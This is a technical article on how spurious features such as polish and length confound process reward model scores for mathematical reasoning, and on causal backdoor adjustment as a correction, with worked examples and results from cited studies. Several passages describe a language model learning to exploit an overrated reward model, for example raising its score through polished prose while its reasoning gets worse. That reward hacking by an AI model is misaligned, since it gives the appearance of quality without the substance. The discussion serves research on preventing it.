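# Correcting Confounded Reward Model Scores for Reasoning with Causal Adjustment

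## How reward scores for reasoning become confounded

A reward model is trained to give a piece of text a number meant to measure its quality. Developers of language models use these numbers to pick the best of several answers and to train a model to produce better ones. For reasoning, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, the quality that matters is correctness, meaning whether each step is logically and mathematically valid. But reward models are fitted to labels, which can depend on other things. Steps that are longer, tidier or full of familiar phrases may get better labels than their logic justifies, and a reward model fitted to those labels will score new text the same way. A property that affects the score but has no bearing on correctness is called a spurious feature. The resulting errors can be large. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that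 a reward model gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

Backdoor adjustment is a standard way to correct for this kind of association. It comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. To see how it can help a reward model, one needs to know how the scores are produced and used.

### Scores and their uses

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score. Its labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets a good label. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one at OpenAI by training GPT-4 to predict, at the end of each step, the label a human had given it. To compare whole solutions, they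 multiplied the step scores to get the model's probability that every step is correct. Others use the lowest step score instead. Multiplying favors shorter solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a correct solution of twenty steps gets 0.36, while a correct solution of ten steps gets 0.60.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between score and label. For a step with label y (1 for good, 0 for bad) and score r, the loss is

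−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Over many steps that the model cannot distinguish, this loss is smallest when r equals the fraction with a good label. A well-fitted PRM therefore estimates P(label = 1 | text), the frequency of good labels among similar texts. The loss does not separate the effect of validity on that frequency from the effect of style.

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The PRM's lead over both an outcome model and a majority vote grew with N. But *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy kept rising with N only when the reward model had 70 billion parameters, and tended to fall when it had 7 billion. A larger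 N raises the chance of sampling a good solution, but also of sampling one that the reward model scores too highly.

Beam search applies the score earlier, to partial solutions. A language model proposes several next steps for each one, the PRM scores the extended versions, and the search keeps only the K highest-scoring. This repeats until the solutions are complete. One overrated step can therefore permanently displace a sound line of reasoning.

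In reinforcement learning, the score changes the language model. Wang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, with a reward at the end of every step. This raised the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Before this training, picking among 256 solutions by PRM score was more accurate than a majority vote on a 500-problem subset of MATH (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards it was less accurate (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM had become too weak for the improved language model. Training may instead have taught the language model to produce whatever the PRM overrates, and the figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

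### How step labels are made

PRM800K, the dataset used to train Lightman and colleagues' model, contains about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Labellers qualified by agreeing with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, so some labels may still reflect individual taste.

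The instructions also go beyond validity. A neutral step must be appropriate, reasonable, correct and limited to computations that a reader can verify easily. A positive step must meet these conditions and also advance the solution. Any other step is negative, so a valid step that packs a long computation into one line can be labelled negative, while the same computation spread over three lines may pass. Under these instructions, presentation affects the label even when the labeller is unbiased.

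In the phase that produced about 95% of the data, Lightman and colleagues ranked generated solutions with their current PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes the benefit as less redundant labelling and more borderline cases. In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that a similar strategy made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as uniform sampling. The selection also skewed the data toward wrong answers. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase ended in a correct answer, against 85.1% in the short phase before it.

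Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with automatic ones. To label a step, a second language model, the completer, continues the solution from that step N times, and a program checks each final answer. Soft estimation uses the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer as the label. Hard estimation gives the label 1 if at least one continuation does, and 0 otherwise. Both labels measure a step's potential to lead to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is valid. Suppose a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it one time in ten. Hard estimation then marks the step as good with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34 when N is 4, and 0.57 when N is 8.

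This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard estimation agreed with their labels 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often at larger N, which they attributed to false positives. They measured the 86% with a 70-billion-parameter completer but generated the training labels with a 7-billion-parameter one at N = 8, so the training labels may well be less accurate.

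The count also depends on the problem. On an easy problem, most continuations succeed almost regardless of what the step contributes. On a hard one, a valid step may have no successful continuations because the completer cannot solve the rest of the problem. The completer's familiarity with the problem matters too, as labels were markedly worse when Wang and colleagues removed the test questions from its training data.

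A newer method, *LeanPRM* (2026), pairs each step with a line of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs, and labels the step by whether that line passes. Translating steps into Lean introduces labeling errors. For example, a sound step that used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ failed because its Lean line named the relevant lemma in a form that the installed library did not accept. In an audit, 26 of 30 failures of this class were judged to be sound steps, and the training corpus excludes the class.

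A strict checker still needs a convention about what counts as an error. The *LeanPRM* labels mark the first step without a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. At three successive training checkpoints, one verifier flagged an earlier step than the ProcessBench reference 158, 236 and then 379 times. This is roughly what we would expect if the model were moving closer to the convention of its own labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a PRM is a learned verifier, so it can be gamed in a way that a check run by a program cannot.

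### Causal graphs and the backdoor criterion

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, and no sequence of arrows leads back to where it started. A variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and independent noise determine its value. When annotators label reasoning, let X be the validity of a step, Y the annotator's decision to accept it, and Z the step's source, such as which of two language models wrote it.

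The do-operator distinguishes setting a value from observing it. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the acceptance rate among valid steps. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is what the acceptance rate would be if every step were made valid, for example by repairing faulty algebra, without changing its source or writing style. In the graph, setting X deletes all arrows into X, because its usual causes no longer affect it. The two rates are equal when X has no parents (Lemberger and Oblin, 2020, *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*), but in labelled reasoning X usually has parents.

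A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a non-causal association between them. The source of a step, meaning which of the two language models wrote it, is a confounder if the better model also writes more fluently and annotators like fluent prose. That model's steps are then more often valid, but annotators also accept them more often partly because they are fluent. Problem difficulty can also confound labels that come from completions, since an easy problem makes both valid steps and successful continuations more likely.

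A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. A valid step makes a correct final answer more likely, and an annotator who knows the right answer may accept the step partly because the solution reaches it. The correctness of the final answer is then a mediator between the step's validity and the annotator's judgment. Holding it fixed would remove part of the effect to be measured.

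A collider is a variable influenced by two others, and conditioning on it makes those two associated. The selection of solutions for PRM800K has this structure if the PRM that ranked them responded to polish as well as validity. Suppose half the steps in a pool are valid and half are polished, independently of each other, and we keep every step that is valid, polished, or both. Half of the remaining polished steps are valid, but all of the remaining unpolished steps are, so the selection has made polish look like a sign of error. This may have been useful in practice, since it gives a PRM polished mistakes labelled as mistakes, but the association is not evidence about how people write.

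A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The shortest kind is X ← Z → Y, where the source (Z) influences both validity (X) and acceptance (Y). A longer one arises if harder problems produce more invalid steps and longer steps, and annotators favour length, which gives validity ← difficulty → length → acceptance. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path. A path with a collider is already blocked, but conditioning on the collider, or on anything it influences, can open it.

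Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, put these pieces together in the backdoor criterion. A set Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, that is, something that X influences directly or through other variables; and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

In the example of the hard problem, difficulty would do, and so would length, provided that validity does not itself affect length. An analyst who never recorded difficulty could still make the correction. When the criterion holds, the effect of setting X follows from data in which nobody set anything, through the adjustment formula:

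P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the adjustment formula from two things that intervening on X leaves unchanged when Z is a common cause of X and Y. The distribution of Z stays the same, because setting X does not affect its causes, and so does the way Y responds to X and Z. The intervention also removes the arrow from Z into X, so X no longer carries information about Z, and each term P(y | x, z) is weighted by P(z). The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) sums the same terms with weights P(z | x), so the correction consists of replacing P(z | x) with P(z). It requires that every combination of x and z can occur in the data, a condition called overlap.

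### A worked example

In an invented dataset of 1,000 labelled steps, half come from a source that writes polished prose and half from one that writes plainly. The polished source also reasons better.

| Source | Validity | Steps | Acceptance rate | Accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | valid | 400 | 0.95 | 380 |
| Polished | invalid | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Plain | valid | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
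| Plain | invalid | 400 | 0.15 | 60 |

Annotators accepted 440 of the 500 valid steps (0.88) and 140 of the 500 invalid ones (0.28), a difference of 0.60. This difference overstates the effect of validity. Validity raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.15 within the polished source and 0.45 within the plain one, so no weighted average of the two effects can reach 0.60. The excess arises because 80% of the valid steps come from the polished source, compared with 20% of the invalid ones.

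Adjustment gives both groups the same mix. Each source wrote half of all steps, so each gets a weight of 0.5:

- valid steps: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775
- invalid steps: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475

The effect of validity is therefore 0.30, half the raw difference. Adjustment can also reverse the direction of an effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug trial in which patients who took the drug recovered less often overall, but adjusting for gender shows that the drug raises the recovery rate by about 5 percentage points.

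The same table also gives the effect of the source with validity held fixed. Polish raises the acceptance rate by 0.35 for valid steps and by 0.65 for invalid ones, an average of 0.50, so in these data it affects acceptance more than validity does. Because a PRM can identify the source from the prose, it can fit all four acceptance rates. If it does, it will rank an invalid polished step (0.80) above a valid plain one (0.60).

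The fault is hard to notice because it seldom shows in data of the same kind. If one valid and one invalid step are drawn at random from the 1,000, the PRM ranks them wrongly only when the valid step is plain and the invalid one polished. This happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so a test on held-out pairs would report 96% accuracy. If polish and validity were unrelated among the candidates, the error rate would be 25%. A language model trained with this PRM could raise its reward from 0.60 to 0.80 by learning to polish its prose, even if it lost the ability to reason.

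Researchers documented this pattern in robotics before anyone applied the causal analysis to language model reasoning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot movements. Their causal graph included "nuisance" variables, which may correlate with the features that matter but do not influence the true reward. The learned rewards ordered 93% to 98% of test pairs correctly, but robots trained on them performed badly. In an itch-scratching task, these robots succeeded 1% of the time, against 97% for robots trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, they succeeded 60% of the time, against 99%, because the reward model had picked up the signed distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the robot approached the patient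 from the front, where the signed and absolute distances agreed, so it learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Song and colleagues later drew the fork X ← Z → Y for PRMs, with stylistic features as Z and the whole reasoning path, instead of its validity, as X. This difference matters because the table above lists the validity of every step, while a PRM in use receives only the text. The figures 0.775 and 0.475 describe two classes of step, so assigning either one to a new step requires knowing its class first.

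## What the adjusted score should estimate, and what must hold

Anyone who adjusts a PRM's score has only the text to work with and must first choose a target quantity, the exact causal quantity that the adjusted score should estimate. Researchers have tried to estimate three such quantities: the effect of the reasoning on its label, the part of the PRM's output that comes from correctness, and the effect of a single attribute, such as length, on that output. The choice matters because a score can estimate its target well and still not track correct reasoning.

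### The effect of the reasoning on its label

Song and colleagues treat style (Z) as a common cause of the whole reasoning path (X) and the outcome (Y). The target is E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone set the reasoning path to x while style kept its overall distribution. The adjustment formula computes it by averaging E[Y | X = x, Z = z] over that distribution.

The paper defines Y inconsistently. Y is a correctness score in the graph, a label in the explanation of the arrow from Z, and the PRM's reward score in the table of symbols. For the argument to work, Y must be the label, because an annotator's taste affects labels directly but affects the PRM's output only through training.

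Song and colleagues motivate the correction with an extreme case in which steps with the favoured feature nearly always get good labels and steps without it nearly always get bad ones. E[Y | X = x] is then close to P(Z = 1 | X = x), so the PRM merely detects the feature. If we set the two rates of good labels to 1 and 0, the adjustment formula gives 1 × P(Z = 1) + 0 × P(Z = 0) = P(Z = 1) for every x. The adjusted score no longer favours style, but it also does not separate sound steps from unsound ones. Adjustment can reveal a dependence on validity only if the labels already contain it.

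### The part of the score that comes from correctness

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, start from the PRM's output instead of the label. They want to remove the PRM's preference for long steps. In their graph, a step S determines its own length L and logical correctness C. Both affect the PRM's prediction P, as does noise N, such as fluency. They want to keep the path S → C → P and remove S → L → P.

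They compare the actual step, with correctness c, noise n and length ℓ, with fixed reference values c\*, n\* and ℓ\*. If P(c, n, ℓ) is the PRM's output, then

- the total effect is P(c, n, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ\*);
- the effect of length is P(c\*, n\*, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ\*); and
- the difference between the two is P(c, n, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ).

This difference is the target quantity. It compares the actual step with an incorrect step of the same length. Since n also changes to n\*, the score still includes the effect of fluency.

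We can calculate this quantity for the earlier worked example by treating its acceptance rates as the PRM's outputs and using polish in place of length. Correctness then accounts for 0.15 of a valid polished step's score, 0.45 of a valid plain step's and none of an invalid step's. Ranking by this quantity would put every valid step above every invalid one, but it would also put plain valid steps above polished valid ones for no good reason. This calculation, too, requires knowing each step's validity first. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the same step with its correctness removed and its length unchanged, so their method has to approximate the score such a step would get.

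They also call length a confounding factor. In their graph, length mediates the step's effect on the prediction (S → L → P). "Confounding" fits better if the cause of interest is correctness, because C ← S → L → P is then a backdoor path, and holding length fixed blocks it.

Like *CoLD*, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) targets the model's output. It splits the content of a prompt and response into factors that affect the true reward and factors that do not, such as length, and requires the predicted reward to stay the same when only the latter change. A reward model that gave every text the same score would satisfy this, so the requirement is useful only if the model also fits informative labels well.

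### The effect of one attribute on the score

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute that is either present (W = 1) or absent (W = 0) in a response. R(1) and R(0) are the rewards for two versions of a response that differ only in W. The average treatment effect is E[R(1) − R(0)] over all responses. The average effect on the treated covers only responses with the attribute, and the average effect on the untreated covers only those without it. Comparing the mean rewards of the two groups would not give these effects, because the groups may also differ in other attributes, such as typos.

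These averages can differ a good deal. In the worked example, polish adds 0.35 to the score of a valid step and 0.65 to that of an invalid one. Four fifths of the polished steps are valid, so the effect on the treated is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41. Only a fifth of the plain steps are valid, so the effect on the untreated is 0.59. The overall average is 0.50. The effect on the treated measures how much the polished steps have gained. If the concern is that a language model will learn to polish its plain steps, the effect on the untreated is the relevant one.

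None of these figures is a score for a new text. Subtracting the average effect of 0.50 from the score of every polished step would take too much from the valid steps and too little from the invalid ones.

Only Song and colleagues' target concerns labels. The other two describe how a trained PRM responds to text, and they would be equally well defined if its training labels had been random. A PRM that ignores length may still reward a step for resembling a textbook solution. Even the effect on the label is only an effect on what annotators or completion programs accept. Using any of these quantities to draw conclusions about correctness requires assuming that the labels measure correctness, which no adjustment formula can establish.

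### Why overlap fails for features of the text

The adjustment formula requires E[Y | X = x, Z = z] for every value z. Suppose Z records whether a step contains the word "clearly", and the step x does contain it. The formula then requires the average label of x among steps without the word. No such case can exist because x contains the word, so collecting more data won't help.

In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) state that, for the three-variable graph Song and colleagues use, the formula is valid if P(X = x | Z = z) > 0 for every x and for every z that occurs. A causal effect is identifiable if any two models that satisfy such conditions and agree on the observed data also agree on the effect. They point out that these conditions can contradict the knowledge that one variable is a deterministic function of others. A feature computed from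 the text is such a variable.

Suppose annotators accept the step x 90% of the time, and half of all steps contain "clearly". The adjusted score is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q, where q is the acceptance rate of the impossible case. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the adjusted score can be anything from 0.45 to 0.95, and a method can only return a single number by using a value of q that doesn't come from the annotations.

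Researchers have found three ways round this, each of which replaces the missing observation with an assumption.

One is to adjust for latent features, which summarise the text without determining the attribute under study. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, use the example of how politeness in an email affects the time until someone replies. Adjusting for the entire email would take care of topic and writing level, but the entire email also settles whether it is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. They divide the text into a part shaped only by the attribute A, a part shaped only by other properties such as topic, and a part shaped by both. They discard the first part and adjust for the rest. Nobody can read these parts off the page, but Gui and Veitch show that two numbers per text are enough:

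η(x) = (Q(0, x), Q(1, x)), where Q(a, x) = E[Y | A = a, text = x].

The effect is then the average of E[Y | η(x), A = 1] − E[Y | η(x), A = 0] over the texts that have the attribute. For a polite email, Q(0, x) comes from rude emails that agree with it in the retained parts. This requires three assumptions: that the graph is right, that both values of A remain possible given the retained parts, and that readers always perceive the attribute the writer intended. The last assumption is more plausible for tone than for the validity of a reasoning step. If A were validity, annotators would have to recognise every valid and invalid step, and their labels would need no correction.

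Another way is to write the missing text, as Reber and colleagues do by having a language model rewrite a response with the attribute changed. They assume that unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they affect the reward additively. Song and colleagues instead edit the PRM's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and take the resulting score as E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. This assumes that the edit changes only the intended feature and, because the PRM's new output replaces an annotator's label, that it matches the label an annotator would have given.

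### When observed labels have a causal meaning

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the assumptions most fully. It studies reward models trained on comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and says which is better. The label L is 1 if the person prefers a. The potential label L(x; a, b) is the label this person would give if shown that prompt and those responses. Each person sees only a few of the possible combinations, and a reward model has to predict the labels for the others. Three assumptions make this possible in principle.

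1. Consistency: a person who sees (x, a, b) gives the label L(x; a, b).
2. Unconfoundedness: the potential labels are independent of which combination the person sees.
3. Positivity: every combination has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Consistency would fail, for example, if some annotators also saw the final answer and judged the same text differently because of it. Unconfoundedness can fail when people judge responses to prompts they wrote.

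Proposition 1 states that, under these assumptions,

E[L(x; a, b)] = E[L | x, a, b].

In the proof, unconfoundedness means that the average potential label is the same among people who saw (x, a, b) as among everyone, and positivity ensures that there are such people. Consistency then allows the observed label to replace the potential one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the standard model of comparisons, in which the probability of preferring a is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The data therefore identify only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, because adding any function of the prompt to r leaves every comparison unchanged. That difference is enough for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same problem.

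Proposition 1 poses a problem for correcting style. If annotators see only the text, and texts are assigned to them at random, the conditional average E[label | text] is already the causal effect of showing that text to an annotator. If annotators like polish, polish is a cause of their labels, and a backdoor adjustment that treats the full text as the cause has nothing to remove. Song and colleagues' separate arrow from Z to Y requires something that influences the label without passing through the text, such as the name of the model that wrote it. Adjustment can remove more when the cause is an attribute such as validity, as in the worked example, because validity and polish can vary separately.

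Positivity is the proposition's weakest assumption. A language model that samples its words at random may give almost any text a tiny probability, but a real dataset omits most texts and usually contains the rest only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the argument to features instead of texts, making two further assumptions.

Latent sufficiency is the assumption that the text influences the reward only through a limited set of features. Some depend on the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task. Others depend on the prompt and response together, such as factual correctness and the response's style and length. If the prompt features only added to the reward, they would cancel out of every comparison between responses to the same prompt, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect this to be rare. For instance, the best length for a summary differs from the best length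 for a story.

Latent positivity says that every combination of these features, for the prompt and both responses, has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It takes the place of positivity over texts. Proposition 2 then states that

E[L(x; a, b)] = E[L | the features of x, a and b].

Its proof first shows that consistency and unconfoundedness, which hold for texts, also hold for features. This follows from sufficiency because the label depends only on the difference in rewards and on independent noise. The two steps of the earlier proof then apply again. A reward model can therefore score a text it has never seen by using the labels of other texts with the same features.

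The features still have to be identified. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a learned set may include features that merely accompany the real causes, and that leaving out a real cause biases the result. They describe their assumptions as sufficient but not necessary, since data from several different settings might allow weaker ones. Reasoning poses a further problem because the features in Proposition 2 are whatever affects the annotators' rewards. If annotators reward length, then length belongs in the set, and a reward model that has learned every feature in the set will reward length too.

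### What limited overlap costs

Overlap can also be too limited even when it doesn't fail completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They used truthfulness (z₁) and instruction-following (z₂), defined the true reward as ¼z₁ + ¾z₂, and computed each preference label from it. They trained the reward model on the texts and labels, without the two scores.

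The experiment used four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. Each set had a fixed correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. The experiment then measured accuracy on new comparisons with the same correlation, and on a second test set, with a correlation of −0.8, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

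| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities opposed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changes, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the damage. Correlation causes only part of the gap, since 4.8 points remain when the correlation is zero. Opposed pairs are probably inherently harder, because the two differences partly cancel. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% therefore better measures the effect of the correlation.

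The reason is that only some pairs show how annotators trade one quality against the other. If one response is better on both qualities, any positive weights rank the pair correctly, so the pair provides little information about the weights. The informative pairs are those in which each response is better on one quality. For normally distributed differences with correlation ρ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of such pairs as 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at zero correlation, about 30% at 0.6 and about 14% at 0.9. A training set of 15,000 pairs would contain about 7,500 informative pairs at zero correlation and about 2,150 at 0.9.

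Every combination of qualities was still possible in these data, so a large enough sample would in theory solve the problem. But the correlations are plausible. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback. In the worked example, polish and validity have a correlation of 0.6, and only 200 of the 1,000 steps are either valid but plain or invalid but polished.

Both qualities in the experiment truly determined the reward, and the labels followed the reward exactly, so the experiment isolates the problem of overlap. With real reasoning data, the labels may also be wrong.

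### Whether the labels measure correctness

Some labelling errors do no lasting harm. Let C be 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. Suppose an invalid step gets a good label with probability α, a valid step gets a bad one with probability β, and nothing else about the text affects these errors. Then

E[Y | text] = α + (1 − α − β) · P(C = 1 | text).

As long as α + β is below 1, ranking texts by expected label gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of being valid. Random errors of this kind only mean that training needs more data. Errors are harmful when their rate depends on the text. In the worked example, α is 0.80 for polished steps and 0.15 for plain ones. An analyst who has recorded the source can correct for that difference, but not for errors that depend on how a step is wrong.

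Labels made from completions, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, test this assumption. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will eventually reach the right answer. Training on completion labels produces something closer to a value model. Adjusting these labels for length or style gives a better estimate of whether the solution will reach the right answer, but it doesn't make them a measure of whether the step is correct.

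*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared completion labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of 61.0% to 66.5%. Larger models were not reliably better. One with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66.5%. All seven were far below the 86% that *Math-Shepherd* reported on grade-school problems, although some of the disagreement may come from PRM800K's own conventions about presentation. When Xie and colleagues stopped counting successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step being labelled, agreement rose, but to no more than 71.0%.

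An agreement rate does not show whether the errors are random. Zhang and colleagues ran more informative experiments, in which they trained PRMs on different kinds of labels and checked what each had learned. They measured final-answer accuracy when the PRM picked the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks. They also measured an F1 score on ProcessBench, which combines the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it passes.

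| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Completion labels gave the best result when only the final answer counted, but the worst when the PRM had to find errors. The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in their labels. The human labels cover different solutions, but their lead on ProcessBench is large for a dataset less than a third the size. All four PRMs scored slightly below a simple majority vote (66.2%), so the differences in best-of-8 accuracy deserve little weight.

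The label errors also seem to vary with the difficulty of the problem. On GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' completion labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, which has much harder problems, the completion-trained PRM scored 19.8 against 44.3. It found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed only 54.4% of correct ones.

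The clearest evidence comes from solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, because the step is invalid but its prospects can still be good. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on *Math-Shepherd*'s completion labels and on PRM800K's human labels. The model identified the error in 1.2% of these cases when trained on the completion labels and in 28.2% when trained on the human labels. We would not expect random labelling errors to cause near-total failure on this particular kind of solution.

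The best way to combine step scores also depends on how the training labels were produced. For PRMs trained on completion labels, Zhang and colleagues got better best-of-8 results using only the last step's score than using the product or minimum of all step scores. With human or language-model labels, the product and minimum worked better. This makes sense if a completion-trained score estimates the chance of eventual success, because the last estimate is already based on the whole solution.

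Changing the threshold for a good label did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step and got the best results with hard estimation, which labels a step good if at least one completion succeeds. Results worsened as they required more successes.

Combining two kinds of label worked better. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the completions and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also concludes that automatic step labels can still be worse than human or language-model judgments, and that filtering by consensus can make them more reliable. The filter may well discard many solutions with right answers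 but faulty steps, since the two methods should disagree on these. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million filtered samples found the error in 56.0% of the 259 Omni-MATH cases, about twice the share found by the PRM trained on human labels.

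## Choosing which variables to condition on

Even when labels reflect validity, holding the wrong variables fixed can introduce bias. As in the worked example, the cause (X) is a step's validity and the outcome (Y) is its label.

Conditioning on every recorded variable can make a causal estimate worse, as Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) show with 18 small causal graphs in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. Some textbooks offer a simpler rule than the backdoor criterion, that variables fixed before the cause are safe to condition on and variables affected by it are not. Cinelli and colleagues show that this rule is neither necessary nor sufficient.

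Some variables lie on no backdoor path. Conditioning on one that influences only the label leaves the bias unchanged and can make the estimate more precise, because the variable accounts for some of the variation in labels. Conditioning on one that influences only validity can make the estimate less precise. If an unrecorded confounder remains, it also multiplies the remaining bias in a linear model by 1/(1 − λ²), where λ is the correlation between the variable and validity. At λ = 0.6, the bias grows by 56%.

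The table applies these rules to the variables that a PRM's developer is likely to have.

| Candidate | Usual role | When the role changes | Condition on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and its difficulty | Confounder | Difficulty computed from the same labels is an effect of the outcome | Yes, with difficulty measured separately |
| Preceding steps | Confounder | Already fixed when comparing continuations of the same partial solution | Yes |
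| Model that wrote the solution | Confounder, because its style affects labels | Influences validity only, if every solution has the same style | Yes, except in that case |
| Annotator or completion model | Influences the label only | Confounder if assignment depends on the problem or writer; effect of validity if it depends on the step | Yes, unless assignment depends on the step |
| Step position | Confounder | Effect of validity if expressed as a fraction of the whole solution | Yes, counted from the start, along with problem and writer |
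| Step length | Lies on a backdoor path from difficulty or writer to label | Mediator if validity affects length; confounder if length affects validity | Only if length affects validity, or if the target excludes effects through length |
| Stock phrases | Lie on a backdoor path from writer to label | Effect of validity if the phrase reports a real check or correction | Only phrases that do no reasoning |
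| Final answer | Mediator, and often a collider | The outcome itself, if the PRM predicts success | No, for the total effect |
| The PRM's score | Collider between validity and style | The outcome itself, if the target concerns the PRM's output | No |

### The problem, the writer and the labeller

Difficulty is a confounder, and a developer might measure it as the share of a problem's continuations that reach the right answer. If the same continuations produced the labels, this measure is an effect of the outcome, and conditioning on it biases the estimate. Sampling separate continuations to measure difficulty avoids this bias. A developer needs to measure difficulty when using one acceptance threshold for all problems, but not for best-of-N selection, which compares solutions to the same problem.

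The model that wrote the solution was the confounder in the worked example because its prose affected the labels. The writer also affects how a score should be interpreted. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that PRMs consistently overestimated the chance of success, and attributed part of this to PRMs not accounting for the lower ability of weaker writers. If a developer has one model rewrite every solution in the same style before annotators see it, the original writer affects the label only through validity. Conditioning on the writer then reduces precision and can amplify any remaining confounding.

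An annotator or completion model normally affects only the label. The validity of a step does not depend on which model continues it, yet Xie and colleagues found that the F1 score of completion labels against human labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 depending on the completion model. Conditioning on the completion model removes some of this variation.

Conditioning becomes necessary when completion models are not assigned to solutions at random. In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used writer models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and matched each solution with a completion model the same size as its writer. If larger models both write more valid steps and complete more solutions successfully, this matching creates the backdoor path validity ← writer size → completion model size → label. Conditioning on either size blocks the path.

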